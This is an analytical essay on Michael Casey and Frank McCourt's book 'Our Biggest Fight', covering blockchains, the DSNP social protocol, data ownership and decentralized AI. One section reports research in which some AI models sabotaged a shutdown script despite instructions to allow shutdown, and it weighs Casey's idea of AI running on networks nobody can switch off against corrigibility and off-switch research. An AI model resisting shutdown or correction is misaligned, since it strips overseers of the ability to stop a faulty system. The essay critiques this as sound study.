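# Michael J. Casey, Frank McCourt's "Our Biggest Fight" and the case for decentralized AI

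## Casey's blockchain books and McCourt's protocol before the two worked together

*Our Biggest Fight* (2024), by the businessman Frank McCourt and the journalist Michael J. Casey, is about who controls the data people produce online. They argue that a handful of technology companies have taken control of it, that this has harmed democracy and mental health, and that artificial intelligence will make the harm worse unless people come to own their data. Casey has since campaigned for decentralized AI, a loose term for AI in which many owners share the data, computing power, models or governance. Each man had worked out much of his position before they collaborated. Casey had written books about blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep and no single party runs. McCourt had paid for the design of a social networking system that uses a blockchain.

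Casey comes from Perth, Western Australia, and spent almost two decades at the Wall Street Journal and its sister agency Dow Jones Newswires, according to the World Economic Forum's *Michael Casey*. In 2015 he left for the Digital Currency Initiative, a research group at MIT's Media Lab, and also taught at MIT's business school. He later became chief content officer of CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news outlet. He co-founded and for a time ran Streambed Media, which set out to develop provenance data, meaning verifiable records of where digital content such as a picture or text came from and how it changed. CoinDesk's staff biography, *Michael J. Casey*, discloses that he owns bitcoin and shares in Streambed, so he had a financial as well as a professional stake in the technology.

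McCourt comes from a Boston family that has been in construction since 1893, and he made his career in property. He bought the Los Angeles Dodgers baseball team in 2004 for $430 million, mostly with debt. He took the team into bankruptcy protection in 2011 and agreed to sell it the next year for $2 billion. He also owns the French football club Olympique de Marseille. In 2021 he founded Project Liberty, a nonprofit initiative to rebuild social media so that users control their own data.

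### How strangers can agree on a record

Suppose a photographer sells a picture to a newspaper, an editor crops it, and a reader later wants to trace the cropped version to its source. Ordinarily the reader has to trust a middleman, such as the newspaper or an agency with an archive. A blockchain offers another way to trace the picture.

The photographer's computer first runs the picture through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string called a hash. The hash is in practice unique to that file and reveals nothing about its contents. She writes an entry containing the hash and signs it with a private key, a number that only she holds. Anyone can check the signature against her public key, which she shares, but nobody can forge it without the private key.

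She then broadcasts the entry to the computers on the network. Each one checks the signature, and together they settle which entries to accept and in what order. Casey and Vigna (2018) call the rule for settling this a "consensus protocol" in their MIT Technology Review article *In blockchain we trust*. Under this rule, a change goes through only if a majority of the other computers agree. Bitcoin, the first blockchain, measures that majority by computing power, because if every machine had one vote, a cheat could set up a million fake ones.

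The network bundles the accepted entries into a block, and each new block contains the hash of the block before it. This link makes past entries hard to alter. If someone tampers with the photographer's entry, the hash of its block changes and no longer matches the hash stored in the next block. The other computers, which all hold their own copies, then reject the altered version.

When the editor crops the picture, the new file has a new hash, so he signs a second entry that names both the new hash and the old one. The reader can hash the picture on the newspaper's site, find the editor's entry and follow it back to the photographer's, without needing an archive to vouch for anything. But this shows only that someone with a certain key registered a certain file by a certain date. The photographer may have staged the scene, or copied the picture from somebody else before registering it, and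 the chain would look the same.

Anyone can connect a computer to Bitcoin's network. Some other blockchains are "permissioned", meaning only a known group, such as a manufacturer and its suppliers, runs the computers.

### From money to information

Casey wrote his first book on the subject, *The Age of Cryptocurrency* (2015), with Paul Vigna, a colleague at the Journal. It is about money. Digital files are easy to copy, so a digital currency needs a way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Before Bitcoin, that meant relying on a bank or similar company to keep a ledger. Bitcoin uses a shared ledger instead. Casey and Vigna later summed up the book's theme as the promise of a fairer global payments system without banks or other financial intermediaries. They were restrained by the standards of the genre, and Matt Ridley, who reviewed the book for the Times, called them cautious.

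*The Social Organism* (2016), which Casey wrote with the social media entrepreneur Oliver Luckett, treats social media as a living system in which ideas spread from person to person much as genes or viruses do. The book is not mainly about blockchains, but Casey's interest in what spreads online, and why, continues in his next book.

That book was *The Truth Machine* (2018), again with Vigna, and it matters most for what Casey later wrote with McCourt. In the preface to the Italian edition, *La macchina della verità*, Casey and Vigna (2018) explain that they had watched interest move from bitcoin the currency to the record-keeping underneath it. Casey was so taken with this that he left journalism for MIT less than six months after the first book appeared. They write that power in today's economy belongs to whoever has the authority to collect, store and share data, and that a small group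 of technology giants holds that authority. They give the example of Facebook, whose hidden algorithm served the company's business model, rewarded the sharing of dubious but gratifying stories, and in their view helped to bring about the result of the 2016 American election. They imagine a world free of the dominance of Google and Facebook, "or the NSA, if you prefer", in which people decide how others handle their data.

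The article that Casey and Vigna published alongside the book gives their fullest explanation of why a shared ledger would help. They argue that every exchange requires people to trust each other's claims about what they own and owe, and that societies have paid intermediaries to keep those accounts. They call the resulting burden the "cost of trust". It includes bank fees, the work of accountants who reconcile one company's books with another's, and the exclusion of two billion people from banking because banks cannot trust the records of who they are. It sometimes includes catastrophes such as the collapse of Lehman Brothers, which reported record profits with its auditor's approval and was bankrupt nine months later. Casey and Vigna then extend the argument from money to data. They describe Google, Facebook and Amazon as "centralized ledger keepers" too, which record our digital lives: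 "In controlling those records, they control us." By this reasoning, if a shared ledger can replace banks, it might also replace these platforms.

I̶n̶ the book itself the argument starts in Azraq, a camp in Jordan that then housed 32,000 Syrian refugees.

The UN's World Food Programme was running a pilot with 10,000 people at the refugee camp. A refugee paid for flour by looking into an iris scanner, and the system recorded the purchase on a blockchain, so that nobody could claim the same ration twice and the agency saved on bank fees. Casey and Vigna treat the camp as a test of their idea in a place with almost no working institutions. They also report that the system was vulnerable because it kept the refugees' identities in an ordinary central database, which would be dangerous if a group like ISIS captured it.

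Later chapters apply the idea to supply chains, identity and creative work. The supply-chain cases, some of which Plus lists in its review, *The Truth Machine*, include the electronics maker Foxconn and a project by Walmart, IBM and Tsinghua University to track pork through China. One chapter covers self-sovereign identity, a digital identity that its holder controls with cryptographic keys, without depending on a platform's login. Another, "Everyone's a creator", is about giving artists back control of their work and building a bank of metadata for it, which is close to what Streambed set out to do. In its summary, *The Truth Machine*, the publisher Macmillan promises that blockchains can "restore personal control over our data, assets, and identities", though it also mentions job losses and a threat to social cohesion.

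### The objection that blockchains have few uses

Critics challenged these claims almost immediately. Kai Stinchcombe, quoted in Murrell's *Blockchain* (2018), pointed out that a grower who has sprayed a mango with pesticide can still record it on a blockchain as organic. The staged photograph and the pork have the same problem. A ledger can show that nobody changed an entry, but somebody still has to inspect the fruit to confirm that the entry is true.

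In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2019) argues that people trust banks because reputation, law and security systems work together, and that legal backstops limit the loss when fraud happens. A blockchain mostly supplies the security. I think this seriously weakens the "cost of trust" argument, since some of what Casey and Vigna count as a cost also provides protection.

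The blockchain skeptic Molly White reviewed a similar book by the investor Chris Dixon in Citation Needed's *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*. She found that after fifteen years of blockchains, Dixon could not name one project with a successful non-speculative service at any scale. His nearest candidate was Helium, a wireless network that was taking in about $1,150 a month in usage fees while investors valued the company at $1.2 billion.

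Casey and Vigna argued in 2018 that the dot-com bubble also destroyed fortunes, but its cheap capital paid for the fiber-optic cable and server farms on which later companies grew. They thought token speculation was paying for a new generation of software in the same way. Dixon similarly argues that new computing platforms need decades. White replies that personal computers and phones needed better hardware, and that nobody has explained what blockchains still need.

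The World Food Programme (WFP) refugee project is a better reply than an analogy because it is a working example. Juskalian, in *Inside the Jordan refugee camp that runs on blockchain*, reported that it was reaching more than 100,000 Syrian refugees in Jordan, and World Food Program USA's *How Blockchain Technology Is Helping Refugees Grocery Shop in Conflict Zones*, last updated in February 2026, still describes it as operating. Nobody uses it to speculate. But Juskalian also reported that the WFP itself kept the accounts, on a variant of the Ethereum blockchain, and an agency that keeps its own accounts could do much of this with a normal database. The case for a blockchain is stronger where several parties need one record and none of them will let another hold it. McCourt's protocol depends on this claim, which is much smaller than the one in *The Truth Machine*.

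### Where DSNP came from

McCourt likes to explain his aim with a story about his family's telecom company, which he tells in Leaders Magazine's *Frank H. McCourt, Jr. and Martina Larkin*. The family started the company in the early 1990s. Customers wanted to switch to it until they learned that they would lose their phone numbers, which their old carriers owned. Most preferred to wait. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let customers keep their numbers when they changed carriers. McCourt wants people to feel as strongly about their whole digital identity as those customers did about their numbers, and to be able to take it with them.

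The phone number story partly undermines McCourt's argument. Numbers became portable because Congress required every carrier to allow it, but McCourt said at Project Liberty's launch that the problems of social media "can't be regulated away". No law obliges Facebook to adopt his protocol.

According to BeInCrypto, the technical idea came from Braxton Woodham, a former chief technology officer of the ticketing company Fandango, whom McCourt hired to build it. In *Delivering the Social Network as Core Internet Functionality*, Woodham writes that by 2010 he wanted social networking to work like email, through open protocols that no company owns. The obstacle was the social graph, the record of who a person is connected to and how they interact, because it seemed that a company or a government would have to store it. When he learned about Ethereum in 2014, he saw that a blockchain could let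 "disinterested parties" store it instead.

Woodham credits the writer Mike Masnick, who had argued for protocols over platforms, and the investor Albert Wenger. He does not mention Casey, and neither does the launch announcement. *The Truth Machine* and the protocol share a diagnosis, but nothing in these accounts suggests that one led to the other. White recommends the same work by Masnick as a way to fix the web without blockchains, and points to networks such as Mastodon that already run on open protocols. Woodham's case for a blockchain therefore rests only on the graph. Each Mastodon account is stored on a server that a person or group runs, and he wanted a graph that did not depend on any such host.

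Project Liberty (2021) announced the Decentralized Social Networking Protocol, or DSNP, that June, with $100 million from McCourt. Of this, $75 million was for a research institute with Georgetown University and Sciences Po in Paris, and $25 million was for developing the protocol and getting people to use it. Project Liberty also promised to reward developers and early users with a token, a digital unit on a blockchain, but Woodham stresses that DSNP has no link to financial incentives. Both can be true, because the tokens belong to the underlying blockchain rather than the protocol, though apps need that blockchain to run.

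### How DSNP works

DSNP is a set of rules, and Frequency is the blockchain that implements them. Woodham's team built a prototype on Ethereum's test networks but decided that Ethereum could not serve billions of users. After comparing more than 30 blockchains, the team chose Polkadot, a network that hosts and secures smaller chains, including Frequency.

Under the DSNP specification, first released on September 9, 2021, each user is identified by a number that need not be connected to their real name. The user controls this number with one or more control keys. As with the photographer's key, whoever holds the private half can post, delete, change contacts, give apps permission to act, or permanently retire the account. Every transaction on Frequency carries a signature, which the network uses to look up the account that is acting. This replaces the platform's password database. Users also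 lose the platform's help desk, and DSNP doesn't require systems to offer a way to recover a lost key, so registering a second key is a sensible precaution.

Storage on a blockchain is expensive because so many computers hold copies, so Frequency keeps only what the system cannot do without. Wade (2022), in *Tiers of Storage*, and Project Liberty Labs' *Making Decentrialized Social Easy*, a guide for developers, describe a division roughly like this:

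| Data | Where it sits | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, public keys, app permissions | Frequency | Anyone |
| Public follows | Frequency | Anyone |
| Private follows and connections | Frequency, encrypted | Holders of the right key |
| Short notices of posts, replies and reactions | Frequency, or batch files elsewhere that it points to | Anyone |
| Photos, videos, documents | IPFS or ordinary web servers | Usually anyone with the address |

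IPFS is a file network that finds each file by its hash rather than its location. A hash on Frequency can therefore show that a photo is the one its owner posted, but it cannot preserve the photo. Wade notes that a file on IPFS stays available only while at least one server stores it.

Few people want to sign a transaction every time they like a post, so DSNP lets them delegate signing to an app. When someone joins through an app, they sign a message that creates the account and gives the app specific permissions, such as publishing posts or updating the list of follows. From then on the app signs on the user's behalf, and the record shows which app took each action. To withdraw permission, the user signs a revocation and a service submits it to Frequency.

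Revoking an app's permission gives users less control than the phrase "own your data" tends to suggest. Anything the app published while it had permission stays valid, and the user has to mark unwanted posts as deleted one at a time with a notice called a tombstone, which tells other apps to ignore them. Only the user and chosen apps can write to an account, but anyone on the network can read what is there, apart from the encrypted parts. A company can therefore copy public posts to train an AI model, or for any other purpose, without permission from DSNP.

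The design works best for moving contacts. Say a woman follows 200 people through one app and wants to try another. Her list belongs to her identifier and is stored on Frequency, so the old app has nothing to export. She signs in to the new app with the same account and, according to Project Liberty Labs' *SIWF Actions*, only needs to grant it a new delegation. The new app reads the 200 identifiers and fetches those people's posts. Her followers don't have to do anything, since their own lists still point to her identifier. She can then revoke the old app's permission if she likes. The mango problem hardly arises here, because the signed entry is the follow itself, not a report about the outside world that might be false.

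Private connections take more work, because two friends need to recognize each other on a public ledger without revealing their friendship to anyone else. Alice's software combines her secret key with Bob's public key, Bob's software combines his secret key with her public key, and both get the same secret. Alice's software uses this secret to compute a short tag, which it publishes. Bob can compute the same tag and look for it in her list, but to everyone else it is a meaningless number. Bob can also prove to a third party that one tag is his without exposing Alice's other friends.

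All of this works only between apps that use DSNP. Someone who leaves Facebook for a DSNP app won't find her Facebook friends there unless they have opened accounts too, and for most people those friends are the contacts that matter.

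## How the collaboration began and what Casey wrote about AI, 2022 to early 2024

On June 3, 2022, a year after launching Project Liberty, McCourt appeared on *Money Reimagined*, the podcast Casey hosted with Sheila Warren. According to CoinDesk's episode notice, *The New Web 3*, he blamed the current internet for abuse, disinformation and people's loss of control over their data, and argued for entirely new protocols. The notice does not mention AI or a book.

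Fourteen months later, Casey recorded a short episode with McCourt over a casual lunch. CoinDesk's notice for it, *Empowering Tomorrow's Internet*, calls it a "tease" for their "joint book endeavor". McCourt's website reposted the notice as *Listen Now* with the date August 18, which must be in 2023 because the book came out the following March. AI was by then a large part of the conversation. McCourt talked about the value of personal information and the effect of machine learning on copyright, and the notice warns that AI algorithms are consuming "vast amounts of personal and intellectual data".

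Neither notice covers who proposed the book, when the two men agreed to write it or how they divided the work. Casey published three columns about AI in the spring of 2023, before the announcement, but he may already have been working with McCourt when he wrote them, so it is unclear whether the ideas in them predate the collaboration.

Casey was interested in personal data before the partnership began. In a December 2020 episode of CoinDesk's *Money Reimagined*, he discussed it with the ethnographer Tricia Wang and Dele Atanda, whose company was building a blockchain marketplace for data. Wang argued that the platforms care less about facts such as someone's address than about data that reveals relationships. McCourt's engineers were designing a protocol around the social graph for much the same reason, but there is no evidence of a link between their work and that discussion.

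### The lesson from Web2

Casey's first AI column appeared on April 14, 2023, four and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Web2's Lesson for AI* (2023), he argued that an internet dominated by large platforms tends toward monopoly, and that AI built the same way could be destructive. He wanted open-source development and collective governance through blockchains instead.

On the same day, Casey interviewed Jacob Steeves, the founder of Bittensor, a blockchain-based network for machine learning. He opened with a *Time* op-ed from two weeks earlier, in which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and that governments should stop large training runs worldwide. Casey was thus dealing from the start with two dangers, control of AI by a few companies and the absence of any control over it. The remedies conflict because governments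 would have to find the big computers and switch them off to enforce a worldwide halt, and a network like Bittensor makes that harder.

Casey's case against the companies runs roughly like this:

1. Social media companies earned money from people's attention and data, and this rewarded them for practices that harmed users.
2. The same companies, or others with the same incentives, control AI.
3. Companies with the same incentives behave in the same way.
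4. So AI companies will harm their users as the platforms did, unless control passes to many owners.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which was doubtful for OpenAI in 2023. The company sold ChatGPT subscriptions for $20 a month and charged businesses by use. Facebook makes money from someone who scrolls all day, but a subscriber who talks to ChatGPT all day mostly adds to OpenAI's computing costs. Much of the industry still works this way in 2026. Anthropic sells subscriptions and metered access, and in February it promised to keep advertising out of Claude.

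But the gap has narrowed. Early in 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest plans, and promised that advertisers would not influence the answers. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and ads it shows them. Meta fits Casey's premise exactly, because it has kept its business model and gained a more intimate source of data.

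AI companies can repeat the platforms' mistakes even if they sell no ads. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up clicks. This supports Casey's worry about AI but weakens his case for shared ownership as the remedy, because a model with ten thousand owners could be trained on the same clicks. In a November 2024 column, *With Decentralized AI and Tokenized Ownership, We Can Fight ‘The Six’*, Casey proposed financing AI through tokens that users own. Those users would share in the profits, but they would also gain when other people used the product more.

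*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, gives a better argument for worrying about concentration, one based on cost rather than a comparison with social media. If AI systems keep getting bigger and more expensive, the few parties that can afford them may capture all the economic value, whether or not they sell ads. The essay treats this as a possible "default path", though not an inevitable one. It also warns that people may hand more and more control to the AI itself in return for economic or military advantages, and spreading ownership would not obviously prevent that.

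### Checking and paying for training data

In *Why Web3 and the AI-Internet Belong Together* (May 19, 2023), Casey argued that blockchains could be used to trace where content came from, check what data an AI model was trained on, and pay the people who contributed that data. He also admitted that they might never do these things at scale. He was right to be cautious, because some of these tasks are harder than others.

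Tracing content is the easiest, and Casey had experience with it from his own provenance company. But signed records like those described earlier cover only people who take part, so a missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake.

Checking training data is harder. If an AI developer publishes the hash of every file in its training set, a photographer can look for her picture, and the developer can't quietly change the list later. But the developer may have left her picture off the list, or trained on a resized copy with a different hash. To catch this, an auditor would need something a blockchain doesn't provide, either access to the developer's computers or a mathematical proof that the listed files, and no others, produced the model.

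Keeping records of who contributed doesn't settle how much each person deserves to be paid. Economists' standard answer is the Shapley value. To calculate it for three photographers, one would train a model on every combination of their collections, measure how much each person's work improves the result, and average those improvements over every order in which the three could have joined. That takes eight combinations, counting the one with no pictures. Thirty photographers would require more than a billion, and a large model is trained on the work of many millions of people. Researchers therefore use approximations, and a company could instead pay a flat fee per picture. Either a blockchain or a bank could then deliver the money.

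### Extinction and the "decentralization mindset"

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many leading researchers signed it. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models.

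Casey replied on June 2 in *What AI Governance Can Learn From Crypto's Decentralization Ethos* (2023). He accepted that governments had to do some regulating, but argued that centralized regulation was not enough and that AI also needed crypto's "decentralization mindset". Introducing the column to newsletter subscribers in *ai needs decentralization mindset* (2023), he wrote that crypto's principles had shaped how he looked at problems since he discovered crypto in 2013. He had applied this thinking on his podcast in June 2021, after hackers shut down the Colonial Pipeline, when he and his guests prescribed a "blockchain mindset" for cybercrime. They argued that a company that gathers everything in one place gives thieves one place to attack.

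The reasoning applies better to cybercrime than to extinction. If the danger is that one company or government will use a powerful AI against everyone else, it helps if several independent parties can refuse. Yudkowsky feared instead that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue goals nobody had intended, no matter who owned it. Dividing ownership among a million people would not change the system's goals, and it may allow more people to start a dangerous training run.

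### If nobody can switch it off

Casey did have a suggestion about an AI with goals of its own, which he offered as speculation rather than as a plan. It can be set out in four steps:

1. An AI might kill people because they could shut it down.
2. Nobody can shut down a sufficiently decentralized network.
3. An AI running on such a network would have no shutdown to fear.
4. So it would have less reason to kill us.

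The first step has some support. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down mid-task, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The general idea that people can make an AI less dangerous by threatening it less also has serious defenders. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that rights to hold property and make contracts would give AI systems a reason to trade with people instead of attacking them first.

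But shutdown is only one way people can obstruct an AI, so Casey's network would remove at most one of its motives for resisting them. People can also change its goals, compete with it for electricity and computers, or build a rival. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues made the point about goals in *Corrigibility*, the 2015 paper that gave this field its name. A corrigible system lets its makers correct it. A system with a fixed goal has a reason to resist having that goal replaced, as well as being shut down, because the old goal usually goes unmet once it is replaced.

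It would also take away the means of correction, and a simple model shows what that costs. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley considered an AI that is unsure whether people would want what it is about to do. Say there is an 80 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 to them and a 20 percent chance that it does harm worth minus 20. If the AI goes ahead at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits for a person who can tell which case it is and stops the bad one, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Writing U for the plan's unknown value to people, the general result for a person who judges correctly is

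E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of leaving the decision to that person, and the right side is the best the AI can do alone. An AI that cares about what people want, and knows it may be wrong about this, therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The advantage shrinks if the person often misjudges the plan, and it disappears if the AI is certain it is right. On a network that nobody can stop, people can no longer get the 8, only 4 if the AI acts and nothing if it doesn't.

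Casey's idea and this research address the same problem, but Casey would remove the switch so that the AI has no reason to fear it. Soares and his colleagues wanted to keep the switch and remove the reason to resist it, for instance by adjusting the system's goals so that it does equally well whether or not someone uses the switch. They found flaws in every version they tried. For example, a system that is indifferent to its switch has no reason to keep the switch working. The problem is unsolved, but a partly reliable switch is still better than none if the system turns out to be faulty.

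Crypto has its own example of such a fault in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum and was managed entirely by code. Casey knew the example well, as he and Warren had devoted an episode to organizations of this type in June 2021. In June 2016 a hacker used a flaw in the code to drain about a third of the fund's money. Ethereum's developers and users argued for a month, then adopted new software that moved the money out of the hacker's reach. They had time to do this only because The DAO's code happened to lock the stolen money for about four weeks. Some people rejected the change on principle and kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. That outcome was tolerable for a currency, but it would not be for a dangerous AI, because the purpose of correcting the AI would be to prevent anyone from running the uncorrected version.

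The rescue also shows that a decentralized network may still have people in charge. Gazi (2025) argues in *In Code We Trust* that the governance of major blockchains is significantly centralized in practice, despite their ideals. If so, the second step of Casey's argument fails for such networks, because a small group could agree to stop the AI, and the AI would have reason to fear that group. The group would also hold the kind of concentrated power that Casey wanted to abolish.

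A position between Casey's proposal and a single owner would be more workable. In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw summarizes the writer Alex Chalmers, who argues that decentralization works only within a framework for setting boundaries and intervening when something goes wrong. Casey's acceptance of some state regulation is consistent with this view, but it is hard to reconcile with his thought experiment, because a regulator that cannot stop a system has little means of enforcing its rules.

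### Consent before training

In December 2023, after OpenAI's board had fired Altman and then taken him back, Casey returned to the subject of who controls AI. He argued on the podcast that a small group of powerful people was in charge, and that companies should open their code, data and algorithms to outside audit. Companies can do this without a blockchain. Meta, the archetypal Web2 company, had released Llama 2 for anyone to download that July, though without the training data that an auditor would want most.

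In January 2024 Casey wrote about AI again, from the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. He argued that the platforms led in AI because they had spent years collecting people's data, and that companies should have to get consent before training on it. Of his columns, this one is the closest to McCourt's cause. By the end of the month the podcast was advertising pre-orders for their book, so Casey now had a commercial interest in the argument.

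The history is only partly right. Google and Meta had enormous amounts of data, but OpenAI, which had the best-known model at the time, had never run a social network. It trained GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, mainly on text that anyone could have collected from the public web, along with books and Wikipedia. Its later lead owed a great deal to Microsoft's money and computers. If people had owned their Facebook data all along, OpenAI could still have built GPT-3.

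People may deserve a say over their data whether or not that data explains who is winning. Casey's rule would reverse the usual default. European copyright law, for example, lets companies mine published work for commercial purposes unless the owner has opted out, while Casey wanted them to ask first. DSNP could not enforce this, since anyone can copy the public posts on it, so the rule would need to be a law. Meta can ask billions of people for consent by updating its terms of service, and most will click "agree" to keep their accounts. A start-up with no users would have to find people and persuade them one at a time. Unless the law also stopped platforms from making consent a condition of use, it could strengthen the companies that Casey wanted to weaken.

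## What the book argues, how it treats AI, and which ideas were Casey's

Casey's demand in Davos that companies ask people before using their data is part of a much larger program in *Our Biggest Fight*, which Crown published on March 12, 2024. Its six chapters cover the internet's obsolete design, people's rights, their responsibilities, their rewards, the rules, and AI. Penguin Random House's description, *Our Biggest Fight* (2024), likens the book to Thomas Paine's *Common Sense*, and it is closer to a pamphlet than to the restrained books Casey wrote with Vigna. The proceeds go to the Project Liberty Foundation, according to Project Liberty's *Our Biggest Fight*, so the book also supports McCourt's campaign directly.

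### An obsolete design

The book's argument starts with the original internet's lack of a way to identify people. An internet protocol (IP) address identifies a laptop or a phone, but not the person using it. In an excerpt in Time, McCourt and Casey explain that this hardly mattered until the 1990s, when huge numbers of ordinary people went online and began to exchange money with strangers. Somebody had to vouch for these people, and the companies that took on the job were then in a position to collect everyone's data.

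In the first chapter of *Our Biggest Fight*, McCourt and Casey (2024) argue that the platforms' algorithms learned from this data that people engage most when provoked. Engagement is profitable, so the algorithms supplied more provocation. In *The race to build a better internet*, Chuck Todd of NBC News quotes McCourt and Casey's description of the result as "a state of perpetual disagreement across the divide", with constant agreement on each side.

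In the opening, which Deseret News (2024) printed, they blame this system for problems including youth suicide, armed guards at school board meetings, talk of secession and the failure to stop fentanyl. They are careless with some of their evidence. Citing ProPublica, they write that in 2016 Facebook collected an average of 52,000 data points on each user, but ProPublica had counted about 52,000 different categories that Facebook used to sort all its users.

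Two trade reviewers doubted that giving people control of their data would make them behave better. Kirkus Reviews' *Our Biggest Fight* (2024) found no convincing reason why they would act in "constructive, prosocial" ways, and Publishers Weekly's *Our Biggest Fight* (2024) called the connection "foggy". McCourt and Casey address this doubt in the book's closing pages, which appeared as Built In's *What If We Lived in an Open Data Economy?* (2024). They expect scams and conspiracy theories to continue, but without dominant companies whose algorithms reward them.

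Experiments give this answer some support. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the apps, but they saw more untrustworthy content and their political attitudes barely changed. In 2025 a team led by Tiziano Piccardi re-sorted people's feeds on X for ten days. Those who saw fewer hostile partisan posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. So the ranking matters somewhat, but owning data doesn't change it, because a user who likes angry posts could take her data to an app that serves them.

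### Data as personhood

McCourt and Casey want readers to think "your personhood" whenever they see "your data". They make the case for this in a Fortune excerpt, McCourt and Casey (2024), *Billionaire Frank McCourt says the surgeon general is only half right*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. You own your DNA.
2. Companies such as 23andMe hold it in digital form, so you should own the digital version too.
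3. The record of what you do online is your "social DNA", which also describes who you are.
4. So you should own that record, and a company that uses it to manipulate you violates your rights as a person.

They treat the first step as something everyone accepts, but the law is less clear. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that a leukemia patient did not own the cells his doctor removed and turned into a valuable cell line. He could still sue because the doctor hadn't told him about the plan, so he had a right to informed consent without owning the cells. European data protection law takes a similar approach. Ownership may even be the weaker protection, since people can sell what they own and lose it for good.

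Much of this data also concerns more than one person. "Our Biggest Fight" mentions that 23andMe told customers in October 2023 that hackers had breached its systems. The hackers got into about 14,000 accounts but obtained data on 6.9 million people, because customers could share information with genetic relatives. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, another of the book's examples, about 270,000 people installed a quiz app that could see their friends' profiles, and the firm obtained data on as many as 87 million people. Individual ownership would not have prevented this, because those who shared their own data also exposed the people connected to them. Any social graph has this problem, since a friendship involves two people.

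Later events justified the authors' worry about who ends up with such data. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a nonprofit led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought the business, including its customers' genetic data, for $305 million.

The most emotional part of the case concerns teenagers. McCourt and Casey describe a 16-year-old in Mississippi who killed himself after a scammer, posing as a girl on Instagram, threatened to send an explicit recording to his contacts. They report that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 62 percent between 2007 and 2021, as smartphones and social media spread.

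That timing doesn't prove the cause, and some studies of individual users find little harm. The authors borrow a reply from the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. A girl who spent hours on Instagram in 2011, when few of her friends did, would probably have felt better if she quit. By 2015 all her friends were on it, so if only she quit, she could end up isolated and even unhappier. A study that compared users with nonusers might then find no harm, even if every girl would be better off if they all quit. This explains how studies could miss an effect, but it isn't evidence that the effect exists. The authors go too far when they call the evidence of a causal link "often incontrovertible".

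Haidt's example also counts against their remedy. A girl who moves alone to an app where she owns her data still loses touch with her friends. It is also unclear whether owning his data would have protected the boy in Mississippi. The scammer threatened him with a list of his contacts, and on DSNP anyone can read public follows. Action against fake accounts, which the authors also want, would have helped more.

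### Responsibilities, rewards and rules

McCourt and Casey call the present order "digital feudalism". A feudal subject lived at a lord's discretion, while a citizen has rights and must respect the same rights in others. Writing in Time, they offer the "American Project" as a model because Americans could revise it, for example by extending the vote. Online, a citizen's duties seem to consist of respecting other people's permissions and not impersonating anyone.

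Citizens would also earn something from their data. *What billionaire Frank McCourt saw online changed his life* (Confino, 2024) quotes the authors' view that organizations wanting people's data "should offer us something in return". The sums may be small. Meta took in $131.9 billion from advertising in 2023, and about four billion people used its apps each month, so handing over every dollar would have given each person about $33 for the year. Americans would get more, because advertisers pay more to reach them.

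McCourt and Casey argue that people already give up their data in exchange for lower prices. Between 2000 and 2022, the prices of medical care, college and housing rose sharply in the United States, while software, phone service and televisions got cheaper. McCourt and Casey attribute the lower prices to the data people provide. This is partly right for televisions, since the manufacturer Vizio came to earn more profit from advertising and data than from its sets. But electronics were getting cheaper long before they could be used to track people.

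The computer scientist Ruben Verborgh raises a more basic objection to any market in data. In *Inside the Insight Economy* (2025), he argues that data is a poor good to trade because anyone who has it can copy it, so the seller loses all bargaining power after one sale at most. Verborgh isn't writing about McCourt and Casey, but his point applies to their plan.

As an example, Verborgh says he would gladly tell his supermarket that his son has diabetes, so that it could direct him to low-sugar products, but European privacy law makes medical data too risky for a shop to hold. He would rather have his phone send the shop's scanner an instruction, for that day's visit, to display sugar content and suggest alternatives. The instruction is of little use the next day, so the shop has a reason to ask for a new one.

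McCourt and Casey rely instead on permission that people can withdraw and on legal protection for digital property. That could work to a degree. Music is easy to copy too, and musicians still sell it because copyright law limits copying. But courts would then have to do much of what McCourt and Casey expect a protocol to do.

This is awkward because they have little faith in government. According to The American Spectator's *Rescue Us From Our Digital Overlords*, they consider it too corrupt, divided and ill-informed to break up the technology companies, though they want it to enforce property rights in data. McCourt also told Confino that he would need government help to get back the data companies already hold.

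Axios' *One billionaire's solution to our tech dystopia* calls the plan "solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that every problem has a technological solution. It also points out DSNP's close ties to Frequency. In Time, McCourt and Casey write that their ideas are "proposals, not dictates" and that rebuilding the internet is a social and political project that needs everyone's participation. This answer is only partly convincing, because they also write that new laws "won't cut it", and they largely want people to participate by adopting new software.

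Axios also objects that browsers such as Chrome and Safari would need to be rebuilt to work with DSNP. This seems mistaken, because the social network MeWe has put users on DSNP through its own app, which handles the blockchain for them.

### AI as the deadline

AI appears in the first chapter as part of the existing problem. McCourt and Casey describe the algorithms behind social media feeds as "a form of artificial intelligence" and predict that generative AI will be far more powerful. They also say Goldman Sachs expects generative AI to replace 300 million jobs. The bank had estimated that it could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, and expected AI to assist many of those workers without replacing them.

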